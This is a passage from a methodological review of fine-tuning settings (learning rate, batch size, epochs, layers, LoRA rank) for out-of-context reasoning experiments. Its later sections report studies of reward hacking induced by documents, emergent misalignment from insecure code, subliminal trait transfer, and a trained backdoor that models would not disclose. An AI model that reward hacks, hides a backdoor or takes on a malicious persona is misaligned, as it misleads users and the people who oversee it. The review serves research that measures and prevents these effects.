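Researchers have proposed many improved versions of LoRA, some with very large reported gains. Lee and colleagues looked at 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 gave results at one fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

The same study then compared variants of LoRA with ordinary LoRA on models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, using four learning rates for every tenfold range. On the smallest model, the best scores of ordinary LoRA and nine variants fell within 0.84 percentage points of each other. On the larger models, which were tested with four variants, the gaps between best scores ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

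Comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. In the Gemma runs at batch size 64, PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, solved 18.1% of the problems at a rate of 0.000063, and ordinary LoRA solved 13.2%. At 0.0011, PiSSA solved 15.5% and LoRA 19.8%. Either method can look four or five points better, depending on the rate. With each at its own best rate, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in best rates to how PiSSA sets its starting values. On one model, the loss around those values curved about ten times as sharply as for LoRA, and the best rate was about ten times lower, which is consistent with the 2/λ limit.

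These results are benchmark accuracies, and the researchers caution that they may not extend to untested variants or larger models. If one fine-tuning method gives a higher OOCR score than another at a shared learning rate, the gap may disappear or reverse when each method uses a learning rate chosen for it.

### Batch size

The effects of batch size and learning rate have to be interpreted together. In the Gemma table, the best rate rises from 0.0002 at batch size 16 to 0.0011 at batch size 128, while the best score hardly changes. This is probably partly because Lee and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so larger batches meant fewer steps. As batch size increases, scores fall from 20.0% to 17.5% to 15.9% at a rate of 0.0002, but rise from 11.7% to 19.8% to 20.3% at 0.0011. Comparing batch sizes only at 0.0002 would therefore make large batches look harmful. The learning-rate multipliers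 in *Connecting the Dots* fit this pattern, since they are lowest at the smallest batch size.

Lee and colleagues found that very large batches lower the best score even after the learning rate is tuned. On a 10,000-example dataset, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, whatever the rank. Both methods did best with small batches.

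Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on batch size and OOCR in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and gave the model definitions that matched the strings to the people. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag (the reliable one) always agreed with the other documents, while those with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new strings, some with each tag. It then answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this.

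The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning. It is OOCR in the broad sense because the definitions are not in the prompt, but there is no latent variable for the model to infer from partial evidence.

In a one-stage version of the training on Pythia-2.8B, an open model, the effect weakened as the batch size grew and almost vanished when a single batch held essentially the whole training set. This was expected because earlier theory suggests that the gradient noise from small batches steers training towards weights at which different examples produce similar updates. Learning from a definition would then also help the model answer questions about it.

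But the models trained with large batches did worse on everything, including ordinary questions, and the researchers say this makes it hard to attribute the weaker OOCR to the loss of gradient noise. They trained the models until they converged, so the large-batch runs didn't simply stop after too few steps. They also say they left most other settings at the software's defaults, so the learning rate was probably the same for every batch size and may have been too low for the large ones. On the smaller Pythia-1B, with five seeds, larger batches again tended to weaken the effect, though the trend may have reversed at a batch size of 32. On this evidence, it makes sense to prefer small batches for OOCR, but a negative result obtained with a large batch isn't necessarily wrong.

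### Running the sweep

Lee and colleagues advise people with limited computing power to fix a small or medium batch size and focus on tuning the learning rate. An OOCR experiment could use the following procedure.

1. Fix the model, the data, the batch size, the number of steps and the schedule. For LoRA, also fix the rank and α.
2. Choose learning rates on a logarithmic grid, where each is a constant multiple of the one before. LoRA studies have had success with rates from 0.00001 to about 0.001, depending on the model and the scaling, so that range is a sensible start. For full fine-tuning, begin with rates ten times lower. The steps should be smaller than tenfold, since a band only three times wide could fall between two of them.
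3. Apply the three checks to every run.
4. Extend the grid until the OOCR score has fallen back to the baseline at both ends. If the best score is at the highest or lowest rate tried, the sweep is not finished.
5. Repeat the sweep for each fine-tuning method and each model, and compare them at their own best rates.

If the OOCR score never rises above the baseline, the experimenter should try lower learning rates until the model no longer learns the training task, and higher ones until it fails the control questions. A negative result is some evidence against OOCR if, at several rates in between, the model learned the task and stayed coherent but still could not answer the OOCR questions. The result applies only to that batch size and training length, and a longer run might still change it.

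## Choosing the number of epochs and the amount of data

An experimenter who wants a longer run can repeat the same documents or add new ones. The number of steps is

T = EN/B,

where N is the number of distinct examples, E the number of epochs and B the batch size. With the batch size fixed, nobody can change the number of steps without also changing how many distinct examples the model sees or how often it sees each one. These three runs use a batch size of 32:

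| Run | Distinct examples | Times the model sees each | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4,000 | 1 | 125 |
| Repeated | 4,000 | 8 | 1,000 |
| More data | 32,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the repeated run does better than the short one, further training on the same documents helped. If the run with more data does better than the repeated run, which has the same number of steps, new examples helped more than repeating the old ones.

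How the examples differ also matters, because a new document can either reword a fact the model has already seen or give it new evidence. In the Locations task from *Connecting the Dots*, the 5,045 documents about each city come from only 1,009 comparisons, each phrased in five ways.

The Coins data are a special case because a coin's bias lies entirely in how often each text appears. The file has 6,000 documents but only 120 different texts (15 formats, four coins and two outcomes). Removing duplicates, a common way to clean training data, would leave each coin with one heads and one tails in every format, so every coin would look fair. A second epoch also repeats texts, but it adds no evidence about the bias because it shows the model the same 1,500 flips per coin again.

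### Repeated text and new text

The most direct evidence on out-of-context reasoning comes from chatbot experiments by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 copies of each chatbot's description for up to five epochs, so each description appeared up to 1,500 times in training. When a prompt named one of the chatbots, the model did that chatbot's task correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this difference to noise in their automated grading. The model scored higher after one epoch than after five.

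They then used 300 paraphrases of each description instead of 300 copies, trained for one epoch, and the model scored 17%. They also varied the share of paraphrases while keeping the dataset the same size. With no paraphrases the score was about zero, and with 10% paraphrases it was already above the 2% baseline. The paraphrases added no new facts about the chatbots, so they must have changed how the model learned the existing ones. Adding epochs after the first failure would probably not have helped.

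An experiment on subliminal learning compared repeating examples with adding new ones. The students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, trained with LoRA on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. High-rank students trained on 10,000 sequences for up to 40 epochs picked up some of the preference, but less than students trained on 25,800 sequences for two epochs. They did worse even though 40 epochs took about 6,060 steps at the batch size of 66, compared with about 780 for the two epochs. The gap widened with rank. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain it, because the experimenters tried three rates at each rank and used the best.

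However, the two datasets also differed in how they were filtered. A language model had screened the 10,000 sequences, while most of the larger set had passed only a simple rule-based filter. If the stricter screening removed sequences that carried the preference strongly, the larger set had an advantage besides its size. The repetition runs also used only two seeds.

One proposed explanation is that the numbers carry the trait at a few positions, where a cat-loving teacher picks a different next number from a teacher that loves another animal. A new sequence adds more of these positions, unlike a repeated one, and only the true preference fits all of them. Similarly, in latent-variable tasks, each new distance from City 50337 to a known city narrows its location to another circle on the globe, while a repeated distance adds no new constraint.

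The original latent-variable experiments used 1,500 flips per coin, about twelve times the 122 that an ideal statistician would need to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to minimise the amount of data, and they left the question of how many examples a model needs to later work. New data is still the better first choice where it is easy to generate, as with coin flips or function values. Where the evidence is limited, as with a fixed list of cities, new phrasings are more likely to help than many more epochs.

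### A score of zero while the model is learning

A run can also look like a failure because the experimenter stopped it early. In one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 sequences from the same subliminal-learning experiments, the student almost never named the cat as its favourite animal for about the first thousand steps, and then the rate seemed to jump suddenly. But the probability the student gave to "cat" after an opening such as "I would be a" had risen smoothly from the start.

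The delay probably came from the way the experimenters sampled answers. They used a top-p cutoff of 0.8, which keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 80% and discards the rest. Here is how that can hide a trait, **with invented numbers**:

| Next word | Probability, earlier | Sampled rate, earlier | Probability, later | Sampled rate, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
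| dog | 40% | 48% | 38% | 47% |
| dolphin | 30% | 36% | 28% | 35% |
| eagle | 14% | 17% | 13% | 0% |
| cat | 10% | 0% | 15% | 19% |
| all others | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The probability of "cat" rises by five points, and its sampled rate increases from 0% to 19%. At the earlier point, a million samples would not have included "cat" once.

Even without the cutoff, sampling can miss early learning. If the correct answer has a probability of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that it won't appear in a hundred samples. Treutlein and colleagues drew a hundred samples per open question about City 50337, which is enough to measure a score of 56% but not to reliably detect the first signs of learning. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read the probability of "Paris" directly and compare it with the shuffled-prompt baseline.

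A small rise above that baseline would be a good reason to keep training before reporting a negative result, though it would not show that the model can use the latent variable.

### Models that generalise long after they fit the data

Some late improvements come from a change inside the model. In the best-known case, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", together with many combined facts, such as the year in which Barack's wife was born. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then it had answered at most 9.2% of held-out combinations correctly, but after about 50 times as many steps it answered almost all of them correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

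Wang and colleagues explain the delay in generalisation by the number of facts the model has to store. Suppose there are N single facts and φ combined facts for each of them. A model that memorises everything stores (1 + φ)N facts. A model that works out the combinations stores at most 2N, one copy of the single facts for each of the two steps. The model learns to memorise first, but training also penalises large weights, which slowly favours the solution that stores fewer facts. In the main run φ was 7.2, so memorising everything meant storing 8.2N facts, compared with at most 2N. When the researchers raised φ to 18, held-out accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Adding data without changing φ did not speed up generalisation relative to fitting the training data.

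Accuracy on the held-out combinations is closer to a training-task score than to an OOCR score, because those combinations had the same form as the combined facts in training. It therefore doesn't show that a failed OOCR run needs 50 times as many steps. The researchers also kept 5% of the single facts out of every training combination, so the model saw them only on their own. Questions that combined those facts are a closer match to OOCR, and the model still scored zero on them after 2 million steps. On a different task, comparing the attributes of two entities, the model did generalise to facts of this kind after long training.

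Later work traced the failure to the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two steps separately. The model first learned to combine facts that had appeared in combinations during training. It later improved on questions where only the first fact had not appeared in a combination, but it never learned to answer questions where the second fact had not. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the same order. The second step takes place in the model's upper layers, and training on a single fact gives those layers no practice in using it as a second step. When the researchers passed the input through the same layers twice, the model generalised to all the question types, which more training had not achieved.

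More suitable data can also shorten training. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model that reuses its layers fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps but took a million to consistently answer questions about the held-out facts correctly. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in both the first and the second reasoning step, the model learned to answer in the same way within 300,000 training steps. When the added questions used the facts only in the second reasoning step, accuracy again rose late, but the model did not work out the intermediate fact and coped worse with new facts afterwards. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. In an OOCR experiment, adding such questions would also make the training data more similar to the test, so success would be weaker evidence of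 out-of-context reasoning.

All of these models were small and trained from scratch, while latent-variable experiments start from a pretrained model that has already learned about Paris. No one has shown a fifty-fold delay in such an experiment. A delay that long would extend the 500-step Parity Learning runs to 25,000 steps. One very long run at a promising setting is a reasonable check, but requiring one at every setting is not.

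### Late and early effects in fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment can appear late in fine-tuning too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and scored checkpoints (saved copies of the model) during runs of about 40 steps. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8. A researcher who stopped there would have reported that the model learned to write insecure code but otherwise behaved well.

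The gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned may be smaller than this suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from a model trained on secure code. A weak effect can be too small to reach significance, so misalignment may have begun before that checkpoint and grown until the test could detect it.

In *BLOCK-EM*, the effectiveness of an intervention against emergent misalignment depended on training length. The researchers prevented the model from strengthening a set of internal features linked to misalignment, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%. The misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

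Other effects appear almost immediately. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that describe Claude, the company's model, as often reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The documents contain no demonstrations of it. This is OOCR in the broad sense, but the model has no latent variable to infer because the documents state the claim outright. Reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% in one model and from 4.7% to 9.1% in another.

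The run lasted three epochs, but the effect was visible at the first checkpoint, after 16 steps, and peaked at step 64. By then the model had read about 59 million tokens (words or pieces of words), less than half of the roughly 150 million in the full set of documents, and had read no document twice. Repeating documents was therefore unnecessary here, though the documents restated seven facts in many ways. The researchers also noticed that fine-tuning on the documents made the models less capable, so the longer training may have done harm.

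### Coins that came out too biased

The Coins models trained for four epochs and learned biases that were too strong. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, every model gave heads a probability above 0.9. The researchers later rescored the models against the learned biases, using 0.97 for this coin and 0.82 for the coin with a true bias of 0.7.

It is tempting to blame the four epochs, but ordinary overfitting does not explain the result well. If a coin lands heads with frequency 0.8 and the model predicts heads with probability p, the average loss is

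L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.8. Extra passes over the same flips should therefore pull the model towards 0.8. At 0.97 the loss is about 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that thinks the coin is fair.

Treutlein and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that it may be a hidden step in OpenAI's procedure, or that the models' earlier training from human feedback may have left them with a tendency to give overconfident probabilities. They report the learned biases only at the end of training, so it is unclear whether the biases passed through 0.8 earlier.

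This makes the OOCR score harder to interpret. A model asked to write code for the 0.8 coin would get no credit for writing 0.95, because the researchers required an answer within 0.1 of the true value. Yet 0.95 might accurately reflect what the model had learned. Scoring against the learned biases instead did not resolve this problem. On the written-code question, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, and the multiple-choice scores did not change.

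### Scoring a run as it goes

If you only score a model at the end of training, you can't tell whether it never learned the latent variable, was about to learn it, or had already passed its peak. Scoring checkpoints during the run separates these cases, and with LoRA the checkpoints take up little space.

1. Save checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, such as steps 8, 16, 32 and 64, and at the end of each epoch. This covers both fast and slow effects without hundreds of evaluations.
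2. At each checkpoint, measure the training-task score, the control questions, and the OOCR score with its shuffled-prompt baseline. Record the probability of the correct answer as well as the sampled rate.
3. Plot the training-task score and the OOCR score against steps, not epochs.
4. If the training-task score is still improving at the end, or the probability of the correct answer is still pulling away from its baseline, train for longer.
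5. If both have levelled off and the OOCR score is still at the baseline, extend one run to several times that length. Then try more distinct data at the same number of steps.

If the OOCR score rises and then falls, the experimenter can choose the best checkpoint, but should choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than that checkpoint's true score.

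A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also not the same as the end of a short run. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from η to zero over T steps. By the halfway point, the rates add up to

(3/8)ηT,

whereas a complete run of T/2 steps with the same starting rate adds up to

(1/4)ηT.

The weights at the halfway checkpoint have therefore moved up to 1.5 times as much as in the short run. The learning rate is still η/2 at that point, so the checkpoint comes before the kind of small steps that end the short run. A constant learning rate removes this problem, because a checkpoint at step 500 is then the same as a 500-step run with the same seed and data order.

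The peak at step 64 in the reward-hacking experiment may be a case of this. The researchers are unsure of the cause but suggest that the learning-rate schedule may have contributed. To find out whether 64 steps are enough, someone would have to train a new model with a schedule that ends at step 64.

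## Choosing which layers to train and at what rank

With LoRA, the experimenter also chooses which weight matrices get an adapter, the small trained product BA. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did best with adapters on all the weight matrices, especially those in the MLP blocks. Adapters on attention alone did worse, even when their rank was raised to match the number of trainable weights. These comparisons used loss on the training task. For OOCR scores on latent-variable tasks, the best evidence so far favours training a single layer.

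### One layer against all of them

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* compares two ways of fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, both with rank-64 LoRA on the MLP blocks. The all-layer runs use adapters on all three MLP matrices in every layer. The single-layer runs use one adapter in one layer, on the down projection, which produces the block's output. The researchers repeated the single-layer training at many layers, and their error bars cover five runs with different seeds.

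Besides Functions and Locations, the experiments also used a task about risk. The model learns to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios where the options are never labeled as risky or safe. At test time, it answers questions about its own attitude to risk.

| Task | All layers | One layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, with 3x + 2 | negligible OOCR score | high score across early to middle layers | 2 |
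| Locations, with Tokyo | negligible OOCR score | some success at layers 14 to 16 | 15 |
| Risky or safe choices | about as good as one layer | about as good as all layers at layers 20 to 30 | 22 |

Someone who trained only the usual all-layer version could have reported that Gemma cannot do inductive OOCR on Functions or Locations.

The researchers chose the best layer by its score on the OOCR test, which favours the single-layer method because they tried it at many layers and the all-layer method only once. This can't explain the Functions result, since a wide range of layers worked. The Locations result is less secure because only three layers worked, though they are adjacent and directly trained vectors worked at the same three. The best layer also differs between tasks, so one can't assume that layer 2 or layer 22 will be best in a new experiment. As with checkpoints, the reported score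 should come from cities or functions that were not used to choose the layer.

The study also seems to train on one hidden city or function at a time, which leaves no other code names for the shuffled-prompt baseline. The comparison between layers is still valid, but the scores can't be compared with the 56% from the original five-city runs.

### How a single vector can produce the effect

For an input x, an adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the output of the matrix it adapts. At rank 64, these additions could point in very different directions for different inputs. To see whether they did, the researchers took 20 token positions from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared the 40 additions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For almost every pair, the similarity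 was close to 1 or −1.

The rank-64 adapter was therefore behaving much like a rank-1 adapter, for which

BAx = b(a·x).

Here b is a fixed vector and a·x is a single number, so the input changes only how much of b is added and with what sign. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

If this is all the adapter does, a fixed vector should work in its place. The researchers averaged the adapter's additions into one vector and added it to the original model. On Functions, this produced OOCR in the early layers, though less reliably than the adapter did. They also trained a single vector from random starting values, without the adapter. Except on the backdoor task, these trained vectors did at least as well as the LoRA adapters.

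Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, or of caution, which many of its abilities use. Training on distances finds a vector that pushes the model towards the representation of Tokyo, because this makes the distances easier to predict. On this account, the model uses the same representation to answer questions about food or language, so it does not have to collect the distances and reason about them when asked.

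The vectors extracted from the safe-choice models fit this explanation, since the words they promoted most strongly included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for the other tasks had no readable meaning. An obvious candidate for a vector that makes the model treat a code name as London is the model's average internal activity on "London" minus its activity on the code name. The trained vectors were not very similar to this candidate or to each other across seeds, so many different vectors must be able to have this effect.

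The word "constant" also needs qualification, because for Functions and Locations the researchers added the directly trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. A run with five hidden cities would need five such vectors, or an adapter whose addition depends on the code name. The finding that one direction is enough may therefore not extend to the original design.

### Did the all-layer runs overfit?

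In a footnote, the researchers suggest that training one layer probably does better because it avoids overfitting to the training set. This is plausible, since the all-layer runs train 138 times as many parameters. The researchers count 46 layers, each with three MLP matrices that share the same two dimensions, and the all-layer runs train adapters on all of them instead of on one matrix.

Accuracy on held-out examples of the training task would test the suggestion directly, but the researchers do not report it for the all-layer runs on Functions and Locations. They also scored only the model's most likely next token, so a model that kept answering with a distance would score zero, even if it assigned Tokyo a far higher probability than any other city.

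The learning rate is another possible cause. Under Adam, 138 adapters can together change the model's output much more than one adapter at the same rate, even though their effects will not all add up. A rate that suits one layer could therefore be too high when all layers are trained. The paper describes the optimiser, warm-up and dropout, and refers readers to its code for full details, but it gives no learning rate and mentions no search over rates for either method. The all-layer runs did work on risky and safe choices, so the method was not faulty in general, but the best rate may differ between tasks.

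These explanations predict different results on the checks an experimenter would normally run anyway:

| Cause of the failed OOCR test | Trained examples | Held-out examples | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised its documents | good | poor | mostly good |
| It learned the task in a way that does not reach other questions | good | good | good |
| The learning rate was too high | variable | variable | poor |
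| The learning rate was too low | poor | poor | good |

If the model does poorly on the control questions, the experimenter should repeat the all-layer runs at lower learning rates before attributing the result to the number of layers. The two methods also trained different MLP matrices, so adapting only the down projection in every layer would show whether the number of layers matters by itself.

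### A backdoor that the models learned but did not report

Every method in the Gemma study failed on a fourth task. The researchers trained models to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise, a hidden conditional behaviour known as a backdoor. The OOCR test was whether the model would report having a backdoor.

The models learned the behaviour, with a validation accuracy of about 100%. But they did worse on the OOCR test than the original model and the models in the earlier study that introduced the task. The researchers conclude that the models failed to generalise to questions about themselves, rather than overfitting to particular examples. This fits the second row of the table. However, the researchers report no learning-rate search for this negative result, and the earlier study's success makes it unlikely that the task is impossible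 for language models in general.

A steering vector also learned the backdoor, which is surprising because the researchers added the same vector at the last position whether or not the trigger was present. They suggest that attention makes the behaviour conditional. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with keys from earlier positions to determine where to take information from. The vector may change the last position's query so that it matches the keys of the trigger words, and those words may happen to carry information that pushes the model towards risk. Without the trigger, no keys would match the changed query.

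To test this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last position with the original model's. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it shows that a constant addition can produce behaviour that varies.

### What rank does to emergent misalignment

The Gemma study used rank 64 throughout, so it doesn't compare ranks. There is more work on rank in emergent misalignment, but the results conflict.

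In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested the idea that a small adapter may have too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contains. If so, very low ranks should change the model little, intermediate ranks should produce the most misalignment, and very high ranks should teach the model only the skill. Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on held-out code fell steadily as the rank rose, while misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

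The peak is weak evidence for the idea. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment was also statistically significant at high ranks, where the idea predicts little or none. Models with lower loss answered in code more often, and the coherence check tends to exclude those answers. Above rank 192, Cundy compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to fit them in memory, so those runs differed from the others in weight precision as well as rank.

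Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a larger effect with no peak at the middle ranks. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same kind of insecure code and sampled 800 answers at each rank.

| Rank | Misaligned, out of all answers | Misaligned, out of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
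| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column falls too, so the decline is not just a result of high-rank models answering in code. But in the 7-billion and 14-billion versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Someone who tested only the smaller Qwen models would have concluded that rank makes no difference.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on three datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Average misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. They used only one seed for each combination, but misalignment rose between rank 4 and rank 128 in all four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the sizes on which Drake and Eberstadt saw no trend, it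 rose from 0% to 23%.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the training data. Drake and Eberstadt distinguish covert data, such as insecure code with no mention of its flaws, from overt data, such as plainly harmful medical advice. They think a model with enough capacity can learn a separate solution for the code, but that the malicious persona is a natural part of the solution for harmful advice. The amount of training may matter too. Nghiem and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for two epochs, with adapters on only two attention matrices in each layer, so their rank-4 models may have learned too little of the task to become misaligned.

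A single rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced it in Qwen2.5-14B by training on risky financial advice, both with one rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Comparing the two setups doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the rank-1 adapter also had a higher α (256 rather than 64) and twice the learning rate.

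Rao and colleagues also show how a detail of the data can look like a property of the model. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Full fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

The results for full fine-tuning also depend on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% with LoRA at rank 32. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the rate was about 22%, and after full fine-tuning on good medical advice, it was about 1%.

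The near-zero result for code has better support than most negative results in this area. It held across four seeds. It also held across learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and one to three epochs, where at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. Fully fine-tuned models often answered in code, which could have hidden misalignment, so the researchers gave the Coder version of the model a prompt that asks for written reasoning. This raised the share of prose answers from about 26% to around 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

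The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Drake and Eberstadt used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs the higher rate. They also used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies the low-rank update BA by α/√r, about 11 at their settings. By the formula from Chen, Villar and Hayou, this scaling lowers the expected ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate from about ten to about three, but the ratio they used was one half. The LoRA models may therefore have been at an earlier stage of learning the code task than the fully fine-tuned models.

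Nghiem and colleagues also found strong effects from full fine-tuning on overtly harmful data. They trained four models with three seeds on each of two datasets, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, and in all 24 runs 17% to 37% of answers were misaligned. They chose the learning rate for each model and dataset by how coherent the answers were. When they trained Mistral on number sequences, about 30% of answers were misaligned, but they excluded this result because the model had broken down at both learning rates they tried, which could have been mistaken for misalignment without a coherence check.

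Drake and Eberstadt looked for the persona inside their models by comparing internal activity on misaligned and aligned answers, which gave them a direction associated with misalignment. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the shift caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. It fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore does not behave like LoRA at a very high rank. Adding the direction to another model that shared only the original pretraining made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

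This resembles the Gemma result, where adding one vector was also enough to produce the effect. But the direction cannot fully explain emergent misalignment. When the researchers pushed a model away from this direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

### Choosing a rank for a latent-variable task

None of these rank results transfers directly to a task like City 50337. Lowering the rank might help if small adapters make OOCR more likely because they rely on what the model already represents. But the single-layer Gemma adapters already acted almost like rank-1 adapters at rank 64, so a lower rank may change little when only one layer is trained. The number of layers seems better to vary first.

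An experimenter with a limited budget could train one layer at rank 1, the same layer at rank 64, and all layers at rank 64, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each. If all-layer training still failed at its best learning rate, even though the model predicted held-out distances well, that would be good reason to think the number of trained matrices was responsible rather than the learning rate.

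## Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning: the dispute over subliminal learning

Researchers have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more thoroughly for subliminal learning than for latent-variable tasks. In 2026, several groups trained the same open model on the same kind of data but disagreed about whether subliminal learning requires LoRA. Later experiments show which settings caused most of the disagreement.

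In most of these experiments, the teacher is Qwen2.5-7B with an instruction such as "You love cats", and the student trains, without the instruction, on number sequences the teacher generated. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways. The trait score is the percentage of answers that name the teacher's animal.

### The case that LoRA causes the effect

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* covers ranks from 1 to 512 as well as full fine-tuning. Each student trained on 10,000 sequences for three epochs, and the scores are averages over six separately generated datasets. Some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

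| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Owl | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 10.9% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 13.5% | 71.9% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

Each preference rises with LoRA rank and then falls. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unstable way for one model to pass a trait to another. They suggest that a student can fit the numbers either by memorising the pattern of digits or by adopting the preference behind them, and that it adopts the preference only at some ranks.

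*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Students trained with LoRA (rank 8, α = 32) on 10,000 examples did acquire traits.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model made it name the animal more often. Undoing the shift along that direction in the student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Students can also learn a steering vector under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently, so the researchers suggest that the effect there is too weak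 to notice.

### What one learning rate does to a comparison of ranks

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports roughly 10,000 experiments, which varied the rank, the animal, the prompt and many other settings. But it lists only one learning rate, 0.0002, and no separate rate for full fine-tuning.

They also set α equal to r, so the product BA has a multiplier of 1 at every rank. By the formula from Chen, Villar and Hayou, the best learning rate then falls in proportion to 1/√r. If 0.0002 were exactly right at rank 8, the formula would give these rates at other ranks:

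| Rank | Predicted best rate | 0.0002 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00057 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.000071 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.000035 | 5.7 |

A shared learning rate would therefore be too low for the lowest ranks and too high for the highest. This alone could produce an inverted U across ranks, even if every rank could learn the trait equally well at its own best rate.

It may also help explain why the preferences peaked at different ranks. Raising the rank at a fixed learning rate is a little like raising the learning rate, so a trait that needs stronger training would peak at a higher rank. Traits do seem to differ in how strong the training must be. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that at rank 1, preferences for frogs, rabbits and kangaroos need a higher learning rate than preferences for cats, owls or dogs.

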